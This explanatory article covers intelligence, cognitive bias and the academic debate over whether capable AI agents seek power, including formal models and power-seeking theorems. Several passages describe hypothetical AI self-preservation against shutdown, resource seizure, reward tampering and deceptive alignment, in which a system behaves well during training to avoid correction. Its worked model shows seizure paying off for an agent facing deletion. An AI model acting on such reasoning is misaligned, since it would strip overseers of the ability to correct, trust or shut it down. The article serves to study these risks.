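# Intelligence, power-seeking and errors of reasoning

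## What intelligence, power and cognitive bias mean here

Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ask two questions about the effects of greater intelligence. The first is whether capable agents tend to seek resources and power whatever they ultimately want. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or a chess program. The second is whether greater intelligence reduces the reasoning errors that psychologists have catalogued in people since the 1970s, has no effect on them, or makes some of them worse. The first question comes mostly from the debate over the dangers of advanced AI, and the second mostly from psychology, where belief in conspiracy theories has become a common test case. Both debates use the word "intelligence", often with different meanings.

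### Two meanings of intelligence

In 1904, Charles Spearman reported that someone who does better than most on one cognitive test will usually do better than most on any other, however different the tests look. Psychologists who measure intelligence start from this finding, and they call the component that the scores share general intelligence, or *g*. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 studies from the twentieth century. In every study the scores correlated positively, and a general component accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more. Some of the remaining differences come from narrower abilities such as memory or processing speed, from skill at the particular test, and from having a good day.

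*g* is among the best-established statistical findings in psychology. People largely keep their rank on intelligence tests from age 11 to about 80, and childhood scores predict exam results, job performance and length of life to differing degrees. But nobody knows why the tests correlate, and Deary and colleagues stress that the tests don't measure many of the differences between people, including some cognitive ones.

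An IQ score places someone among other people, with 100 as the average. That makes it a poor measure for a machine, whose performance might exceed a person's many times over. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would cover humans, dogs, robots and chatbots alike. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Reasoning, planning and learning do not appear in the definition. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones an agent happens to have. Their formal version is a weighted sum:

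$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment in the set E of all environments, V is how well the agent does in that environment, and w is that environment's weight.

How agents rank depends heavily on the weights given to different environments. If one specialist scores 0.9 in mathematics and 0.1 in politics, and another scores the reverse, both total 0.5 when the two environments have equal weight. If politics gets three quarters of the weight, the politics specialist leads by 0.7 to 0.3. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that all forms of intelligence fit on one scale. Positive correlations between tests give this assumption some support for people, but for all possible agents it is a choice made in writing the formula.

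AI developers usually report a system's capability, meaning what it can do, as shown by its performance on tasks. This is a more modest claim than saying it has either kind of intelligence.

### Intelligence and power

Power is, broadly, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Theorists have formalised it in several ways, but even this loose definition is very close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many environments. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which he gave more or less their definition. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that the definition would make Stalin the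 most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter had noticed a similar problem with animals. If survival or number of offspring counted as success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

If intelligence means success at goals, the claim that intelligent agents gain power is partly true by definition. Many goals, in many environments, require money, allies or control over other people, and an agent that cannot get these will fail at those goals and score lower on intelligence. Some ability to gain power is therefore part of what the word means, and no study could show otherwise. If intelligence instead means *g*, the claim is empirical and might be false.

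The Stalin example is a little overstated. Legg and Hutter's measure sums an agent's performance over many environments, whereas Stalin's record comes from a single one, in which a party and then a state obeyed him. A fair test would put Stalin and a physicist in the same range of starting positions and see who did better. Nobody can run that test, so people look at who holds power, and in doing so they treat ability as a synonym for results.

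Patel also considers the alternative of defining intelligence as skill with abstract concepts. By that definition, the most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent. He suggests that extreme power might correlate even less with this skill than with height, though he offers no data. He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to collaborate, and that training AI systems on tasks such as coding makes them smarter without giving them much of either. He does not deny that an AI system could seek power.

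Some readers disagreed. One commenter under the essay on Patel's blog asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, to make the point that a trait can matter a lot even if the people at the top don't have the most of it. Another, replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a capable AI model can run as thousands of nearly identical copies, which might pursue shared goals together in ways that people would struggle to prevent. Neither reply addresses the point about definitions, but both make it less reassuring that physicists don't run the world.

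### Goals and the means to them

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who has decided to give up smoking. It is rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no steps at all.

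Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose means when the outcome is uncertain. Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, which gives

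0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4,

so she should take the umbrella. Philosophers dispute whether all rational preferences fit this scheme. The encyclopedia's companion article, *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), sets out four difficulties: infinite values, goods that no common scale can compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

The formula works whatever the walker wants. If she loves getting soaked, she can use the same method with different numbers. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) separates ends from means in a similar way. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like two axes on a graph.) Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An AI system far more intelligent than any human could therefore,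 in principle, care only about calculating digits of pi.

Bostrom cautions that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and that a clever mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, not how likely a given goal is in the systems people actually build or how hard it would be to instil a good one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the modest practical conclusion that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system will care about human welfare or be averse to power. Bostrom pairs the thesis with a separate one, instrumental convergence, which holds that some instrumental goals serve a very wide range of final goals.

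Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for AI catastrophe relies on two different kinds of intelligence. The premise that a superintelligent system would escape human control assumes general intelligence, like a human's but greater, while the orthogonality thesis concerns the narrower skill of finding means to a given end. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals. Someone raised to live for counting grains of sand could come to find this pointless and stop, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same. Their objection shows that nobody should assume an advanced system will never question its goals, but it doesn't show that the questioning would lead to good ones. Bostrom had already allowed that moral beliefs might motivate by themselves, and answered that an agent with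 other, strong enough desires could still act on those desires instead.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology against separating intelligence from values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it from the start, and scenarios that assume a complete split between the two are, on this view, unrealistic. This is a reason to doubt that every pairing of intelligence and goal is equally likely to arise, but it has less force against the claim that every pairing is possible in principle.

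### Good choices and true beliefs

Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, distinguish instrumental rationality (acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs) from epistemic rationality (holding beliefs that fit the evidence). The walker with the umbrella can have the first without the second. Suppose the evidence supports only a 20% chance of rain, but she has misread the forecast as 60%. Taking the umbrella is the right choice given what she believes, even though, on the evidence, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 8, against 5 for taking it.

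This is why the questions about power and reasoning errors need separate answers. Power-seeking concerns what an agent pursues, which is different from how well it judges. Stalin gained more power than almost anyone in history, yet he backed Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity. Conversely, an AI system might forecast very well without seeking resources beyond its task. AI researchers draw a related distinction between capability and propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. The two questions are still connected, because an agent that judges badly will often choose poor ways to pursue its goals, including power.

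### Cognitive bias and conspiracy belief

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a norm of logic, probability or rational choice. "Systematic" means that the errors lean in one direction, so averaging over many people or attempts does not remove them. A well-known example comes from a 1983 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which describes a woman named Linda who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People tend to judge it more likely that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

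Leung, Wong and colleagues repeated a later version of the experiment with 1,032 people. The effect appeared for Linda but not for a second character, James, so the size of a bias can depend heavily on the wording of the story. According to *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that Kahneman and Tversky took too narrow a view of the norms of reasoning, and that asking people for the probability of a single event is an artificial task that makes so-called errors more likely. Any count of biases therefore depends on which norm the researcher chooses.

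Some errors come from accepting the first answer that comes to mind. Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test of 2005 measures this tendency. In its most famous question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + £1, so 2*x* + £1 = £1.10 and the ball costs 5 pence. The hard part is stopping to check, since the arithmetic is easy. According to Stanovich and West, Frederick found that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10 pence, which is one of several signs that intelligence tests miss parts of rational thinking. Psychologists use the test to measure analytic thinking, the habit of checking and overriding a first intuition, although a good score also takes some numerical skill.

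Conspiracy belief is the belief that a group is secretly working toward a harmful end. Researchers measure it by asking people whether they believe specific theories, such as that the moon landing was faked, or general statements, such as that secret groups control world events. Some conspiracies are real. In the Watergate affair, men working for President Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in 1972, and the White House covered it up. Anyone who suspected this at the time was right, so a conspiracy belief is an error only when the evidence goes against it. Researchers therefore cannot tell from questions about general suspicion alone whether a person is credulous or well informed.

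### How to read a correlation

Most of the evidence about people comes as correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship between two traits and 1 for a perfect one. Its square gives the share of the variance (the spread between people) in one trait that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4%. If two traits are unrelated, 50% of people above the median on one are also above the median on the other. For normally distributed traits with a correlation of 0.2, the figure is about 56%.

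| Correlation | Share of variance | Above the median on both, out of those above it on one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

Correlations in intelligence research span most of this range. Deary and colleagues cite correlations of up to 0.8 between test scores at about 11 and national exam results at 16, and of 0.15 to 0.2 between childhood scores and mortality. The mortality correlation is small, but it corresponds to a 20–25% lower risk of death over the following decades for every additional 15 IQ points. A weak correlation is little help in predicting what will happen to any one person, but it can still matter across a population. A correlation can also understate a relationship if the people sampled are too similar. Students at a selective university, for example, all score fairly high on intelligence tests,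 which tends to weaken any correlation between their scores and other measures.

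## Why almost any goal could call for resources and power

A cancer charity and a drug cartel want very different things, but both need money and people they can trust. The argument that capable agents will seek power generalises from cases like this. Many of the means that would help an agent reach its final goal would also help with almost any other goal. Someone who doesn't know an agent's final goal might therefore still predict some of what it will try to get.

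The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He called the shared means "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His running example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a chess-playing robot. He predicted that, unless its designers were very careful, a powerful enough chess robot would resist attempts to switch it off, copy itself onto other people's machines and steal resources. These behaviours would follow from the goal of playing chess, even though nobody had programmed them into the robot.

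Bostrom gave the argument a more cautious form in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that takes willpower to resist. Most people have good reason to file a tax return whatever their other goals, but it would be odd to say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom also expected the prediction to be more reliable for more intelligent agents, since agents that are better at means-ends reasoning are more likely to notice what would help them.

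### The means that most goals share

Self-preservation is the simplest case. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues roughly that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it will play no chess once someone turns it off. The argument doesn't require the robot to fear death, but the robot's goal must extend into the future, and its presence in that future must make a difference. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and add that survival helps a coffee-fetching robot only until the errand is done. Unlike people, software can be copied, and Bostrom notes that a program may have little reason to care what happens to one copy if an exact copy with the same goal is running elsewhere.

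That is why he considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival. An agent is more likely to work toward its present goal in the future if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The argument covers only final goals, and an agent will readily change its plans and subgoals whenever it learns something useful.

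Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. An agent might benefit from adopting a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and letting others see that desire, because the credible threat might deter attacks. It might also adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will make deals with it. It might delete part of its goal if that part takes up a lot of memory and is unlikely ever to matter. A system running out of money might let a marketer pay it to start promoting products if the alternative was shutdown. People also change their final goals fairly readily. In Bostrom's example, someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have a child, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

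A system that finds a better learning algorithm performs better in everything it does afterwards, so Omohundro expected such systems to look for ways around any ban on self-improvement. If programmers gave a system an aversion to changing itself, it might build a second system to do the computations it couldn't do itself. He also thought that improvement would push agents toward maximising expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for life, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better by their own standards, and an adversary could charge them for every leg. An agent that could inspect itself would have a reason to remove such flaws before anyone exploited them.

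Bostrom is more doubtful that almost any goal would give an agent reason to become more intelligent. An agent that never meets the clever adversary, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. An agent with good advisers may not need to be clever itself. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of the brain it no longer needs. Intelligence is a means to an agent's goals, but it uses resources, so the agent has reason to want more of it only while the benefits outweigh the resources used. Bostrom thinks the benefits could be enormous for an agent with very ambitious goals that has a chance to become the first superintelligence.

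Resources are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter, and observes that an agent has no automatic reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't expect a superintelligence without rivals to stop at some comfortable level just because much human acquisitiveness is about status. Once an agent can build probes that copy themselves, it can colonise a large part of the universe by launching just one. Since this takes so little effort, even a small benefit would justify it. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the extra resources to build computers to plan with and defences for the planet. The reasoning doesn't carry over to an agent without such technology, which may find that gathering resources isn't worth the effort, or to one whose equally powerful competitors have already taken them.

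The argument assumes an agent whose goals and knowledge concern the wider world. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves that its programmers gave it to search. More computing power would let it search that space more deeply, but it would never find a move that disables its off switch, because no such move exists in chess. This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it shows that raw ability at a task isn't enough to make the argument apply. The objection is weaker against a system that writes software, sends emails and knows how the computers it runs on work, because the space it searches includes the off switch.

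### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any price

Bostrom's thesis runs from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the step is much larger than it looks, and that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a further and larger one. Applied to power, his three claims are:

- **Goal Realization:** power would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
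- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is hard to deny. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals. But it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large sum. Getting from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit therefore requires assuming that the agent has no other goals that weigh heavily enough against seeking power. It also requires assuming that the agent behaves like something that has goals and optimises for them, which might not be a good description of every AI system.

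The argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a premise about how far an agent would go in pursuing a goal. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Few people go as far as robbing banks, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. Many people would fail if they tried, but Thorstad points out that most also find the prospect rather unappealing.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, makes much the same point with the example of a father who wants enough money and influence to look after his children. He needs some power to care for them, but it doesn't follow that more power is better for him no matter how much he already has. Svarc argues that anyone who predicts destruction needs to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is an AI system's best option all things considered, even when doing so destroys humanity. That claim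 is far less plausible than the claim that power is useful.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose paper Svarc was criticising, largely concede the point about degree in their reply. They had meant instrumental convergence only as one of several reasons to lower the probability that AI goes well, not as proof that AI systems will destroy humanity, and a reduction of a few percentage points is enough for that purpose. This use of the argument is reasonable, but much more modest than Omohundro's prediction about almost every sufficiently powerful system.

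### When seizing resources pays

A simple model shows what decides whether an agent that could use more resources will take them by force. Suppose an agent either achieves its goal, which has a utility of 1, or fails, which has a utility of 0. If it works directly with what it has, it succeeds with probability *p*. With extra resources it would succeed with a higher probability, *q*. But the resources belong to someone else, and with probability *s* the owners or the authorities stop the agent, which then fails completely. Seizing the resources has the higher expected utility when

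$$(1-s)\,q>p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s<1-\frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose a weak agent succeeds with probability 0.3 directly and 0.6 with the extra resources. Seizing them improves its odds if the chance that someone stops it is below 1 − 0.3/0.6, or 50%. A strong agent succeeds with probability 0.9 directly and 0.95 with the resources, so for it the chance must be below 1 − 0.9/0.95, or about 5%. The strong agent has much less to gain, because it would probably succeed anyway.

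Greater ability therefore makes a seizure more likely to work, but it can also make the seizure less worthwhile. Suppose the weak agent would fail to get away with it 80% of the time and the strong agent only 10% of the time. Neither should try, because seizing would cut the weak agent's chance of achieving its goal from 0.3 to 0.12 and the strong agent's from 0.9 to 0.855. If the strong agent became so capable that it faced only a 1% risk, seizing would raise its chance to about 0.94, so it should try. Cappelen and colleagues have this situation in mind when they say that deterrence, which helps keep the peace between countries, may not work on an AI system vastly more powerful than humanity.

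Now suppose the agent also minds harming people, and that the harm lowers the outcome's value to the agent by *c*, whether or not the seizure succeeds. The condition becomes *s* < 1 − (*p* + *c*)/*q*. A *c* of 0.1, a tenth of the value of achieving the goal, affects the two agents very differently.

| | Succeeds directly | Succeeds with resources | Seizing pays if the risk of failure is below | The same, with a harm cost of 0.1 |
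|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% | 33% |
| Strong agent | 0.9 | 0.95 | 5% | never pays |

The strong agent can gain at most 0.05 by taking other people's property, so it won't take it if it counts the harm as a loss of more than 0.05, even if nobody could stop it. This illustrates Thorstad's point about the bank with numbers. An agent that can already get most of what it wants without taking other people's property needs only a modest aversion to harm to leave that property alone.

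A strong agent has more reason to seize resources if its position is bad. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems might live under quite hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them with better models and frustrate most of their goals. Suppose the strong agent expects its operators to delete it soon, so that its chance of succeeding directly falls from 0.9 to 0.2. If it gives no weight to harm, seizing the resources now is the better choice unless the risk of failure is above 79%. The agent is now desperate, and its ability no longer gives it a reason to hold back.

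Everything so far concerns a bounded goal, whose utility cannot exceed 1. An agent with such a goal still has an incentive to get more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. If it is 99.99% sure and another round of checks would bring it to 99.999%, seizing the equipment for that round is worthwhile only if the risk of failure is below about 0.009%, or roughly one in 11,000. Bostrom says an agent that faces no risk and cares about nothing else will keep checking forever, but even a very small risk or competing concern would make it stop.

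An unbounded goal has no such ceiling, and how much difference this makes depends on how fast the returns diminish. Imagine an agent with 10 units of resources that would have 10 million after a successful seizure and 1 after a failed one. If its utility rises with the logarithm of its resources (by one point each time they grow tenfold), it has 1 point now and would have 7 or 0. Seizing is then worthwhile if the risk of failure is below 6/7, or 86%. If its utility equals the amount of resources, seizing is worthwhile up to a risk of about 99.9999%. To be deterred by the harm it would cause, this second agent would have to count that harm as over a million times as bad as losing its original stake, while six times as bad would be enough for the first.

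This is why writers who worry about power-seeking usually imagine an agent that wants as many paperclips, or as many digits of pi, as it can get. Greater ability doesn't satisfy such an agent, because there is always more to do. The strong agent in the table was safe partly because its task stayed the same size as its ability grew. People often take on more ambitious projects as they become more capable, and Ngo and colleagues expect something similar of AI systems. Their goals may extend to larger scales and longer periods than those they were trained on.

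### Where dangerous goals might come from

The model leaves open what real AI systems will want. The main informal defence of the catastrophe argument addresses that question. A system is called misaligned if its goals conflict with what people want from it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) argues that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. It also argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy. According to the paper, some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, this will grow until humanity has lost all control, and the loss will be an existential catastrophe. The argument relies on power-seeking only by misaligned agents, so Carlsmith doesn't need the claim that a well-meaning agent would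 try to take over.

Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but no one would worry about it. The argument requires systems with a much worse fault. They might place far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. Or they might value some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs even a proper concern for people, which he calls rapid swamping. In the model, the first fault corresponds to a harm cost close to zero, and the second to an unbounded goal whose returns diminish slowly or not at all.

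Carlsmith's longer wording of the premise about difficulty avoids the green tea case. As quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), it is about how hard it is to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives. A system with a goal involving green tea passes this test if it leaves people alone. But the longer wording assumes much of what instrumental convergence was supposed to show. The review lists misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, which makes it easier to see what evidence each would need.

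Ngo and colleagues try to supply the missing mechanism. They consider a system that first learns from a large amount of text and other data, and then learns by reinforcement, in which an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The rewards are based on human judgements. They expect such a system to learn the goals that are most consistently correlated with reward, which may differ from the goals its trainers intended.

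The people who reward an AI system during training make mistakes. In one experiment, researchers tried to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that the claw appeared to the human judges to be holding the ball. If judges reward false but convincing answers across many tasks, a more advanced system might learn to aim to convince them. It might also learn to aim for the recorded reward itself, since tampering with the record would earn a high score on any task.

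Accidental patterns in training could also lead a system to seek resources as a final goal, even when the rewards are correct. In a toy environment where an agent needed keys to open boxes, and boxes outnumbered keys, the agent learned to collect keys. When researchers tested it with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Many real tasks require resources, so Ngo and colleagues suggest that training might reinforce acquiring them until it becomes a goal in its own right. Such a system would be dangerous, but unlike the chess robot, it would not have reasoned that resources were a means to some other goal.

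Thorstad doubts that faults like these will grow large enough. The key collector was a very simple agent, and a system trained on text from almost every area of human knowledge is less likely to confuse keys with success. He also tested a thought experiment of Russell's, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive tumours to run more trials. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this aim, and asked whether it would consider infecting people. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

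This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such instructions, and it makes the crudest stories about literal-minded machines look dated. But the dispute is about what models tend to do, and the ability to describe good conduct is weak evidence of that. Ngo and colleagues had already made this distinction in general terms. A system may understand what its developers wanted, but it doesn't choose its own goals. The training algorithm shapes them, and it favours goals that earn reward and are simple to represent, whether or not they are good.

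They also think that a decent goal alongside a bad one may not prevent harm. Suppose a system has learned to value both honesty and making as much money as possible. If its notion of honesty differs even slightly from ours, some of the money-making schemes it can think of will probably count as honest by its standards and dishonest by ours. The better it is at thinking of schemes, the more of these it will find. In the model's terms, the agent's harm cost is zero for certain kinds of harm. Legislators have similarly never managed to eliminate tax avoidance, though most taxpayers still pay roughly what they owe. How bad the loopholes would be depends on how hard the system tries to exploit them, which neither side has quantified.

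Thorstad accepts that bad goals could be difficult to find by testing, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain nothing by announcing it. Ngo and colleagues describe how this difficulty could arise in training. A system with a bad long-term goal and enough knowledge of its own situation would have reason to behave well for the time being. Good behaviour makes people more likely to trust it and deploy it widely. It also earns a high reward, which makes the training algorithm less likely to change the system's goals. They call this deceptive alignment. When trainers catch and penalise some misbehaviour, the system may learn to behave better or to misbehave less visibly.

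This defence weakens the evidence that a given system's goals are good, because a well-behaved system and a deceptive one could pass the same tests, but it isn't evidence that the goals are bad. Someone who already thought dangerous goals unlikely can accept the defence and stay fairly calm, while someone who started at even odds will get little reassurance from a clean test result. Thorstad's objection about degree still stands, but he could be wrong about a particular system without anyone finding out in time.

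### Whether an agent must keep its goals

A deceptive system would be protecting its goals from change, so the story about deception depends on the claim that agents have reason to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. On their view, an agent that drops a goal and then does nothing to achieve it is at no point irrational, because it never neglects the means to a goal it still has.

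In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplifies one of the paper's own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press the button. According to the timing argument, she has done nothing irrational, because she takes the means to her goal by painting on the first day, and by the second day, when she stops, she no longer wants a blue wall.

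The critic answers that she went wrong when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and pressing the button was necessary for that. On this view, skipping a necessary step makes someone instrumentally irrational, even if she has stopped caring by the time the wall goes unpainted. Southan and colleagues, who had considered this objection, agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need later. But they make an exception when the means you give up is the goal itself, because then you never fail at a goal you still have.

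The critic has the better argument, at least where the goal is about the world. Marian wants a blue wall, not merely to avoid failing at whatever goals she has tomorrow. Someone who has decided to quit smoking may know that an evening among smokers would make her stop wanting to quit. She has a reason to stay at home, even though by the end of the evening she wouldn't mind having given up. The exception is also hard to limit. An agent that lets someone destroy it has no goals afterwards either, so the same reasoning seems to excuse it from protecting its own existence.

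Some of the disagreement is about how an agent evaluates its future. Other commenters write the two possibilities as formulas, where *s* with subscript *t* is the state of the world at time *t*, and *V* is the value the agent places on it:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{0}(s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t}(s_t)\Big]$$

An agent of the first kind judges every future state by the values it has now, while an agent of the second kind judges each state by the values it will have at the time. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day for ten days, and could switch after the first day to wanting and making 10 cakes a day instead. Keeping its goal is worth 100 by its present values and switching is worth 10, so an agent of the first kind will resist the switch. For an agent of the second kind, both options are worth 100, so it has no reason to resist. It would even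 welcome a switch to a trivially easy goal, such as wanting the sun to rise, so anyone who needs paperclips would have little reason to design it this way.

Southan narrows the claim in the same discussion, accepting that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and saying that the paper doesn't predict what AI systems will do. He also finds it plausible that developers will build systems of the first kind, since people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. But that forecast depends on how particular systems are made, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold for almost any intelligent agent, including ones quite unlike people or present-day AI.

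## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, from examples. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to turn the argument into theorems, which requires exact definitions of "power" and "most goals". The proofs are sound, but what they imply about AI systems depends on how well those definitions fit real goals and situations.

### A measure of power

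The best-known results use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions that unfold over time. At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action, which leads to the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. Only the present state and action affect what comes next. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. A policy specifies an action for every state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount rate, γ, so delay removes most of a reward's value when γ is near 0 and very little when γ is near 1. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

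Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, left the reward function blank and asked what the layout of the states alone implies about optimal behaviour. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each reward function stands for a goal, and a state's power is roughly how well an agent starting there could do, on average, if its reward function came at random from some distribution *D*:

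$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is a reward function, and *V*\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state *s* onward. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

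Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. "Off" leads to a single end state, where the agent stays for good. "On" leads to a corridor with three doors, each leading to a different end state. Every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has no choice there and the average reward is 1/2. The corridor has a power of 3/4, because the agent can pick the best of three end states, and the highest of three rewards averages 3/4.

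An extremely patient agent cares only about where it ends up, since it will spend nearly all its time there. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them can be reached only by staying on, so that choice is optimal three times in four. With 99 doors, it would be optimal 99 times in 100. An extremely impatient agent compares only the off state and the corridor, so each button is optimal half the time. For agents in between, the probability that staying on is optimal is 1/2 + γ/4.

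### What "most reward functions" means

An AI system's goals aren't chosen at random, so Turner and colleagues state their theorems in a way that applies to any reward function. They consider every possible way of rearranging the function's rewards among the states. For example, if four end states, including the off state, have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. The off state has the reward of 4 in six of them, and staying on is optimal for a patient agent in the other 18.

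Here, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many arrangements of its rewards favour the claim as oppose it. This is weaker than it sounds, because it allows ties. If three of the end states have a reward of 1 and the fourth has 0, staying on is strictly better in only one of the four arrangements. In the other three, both buttons lead to a reward of 1.

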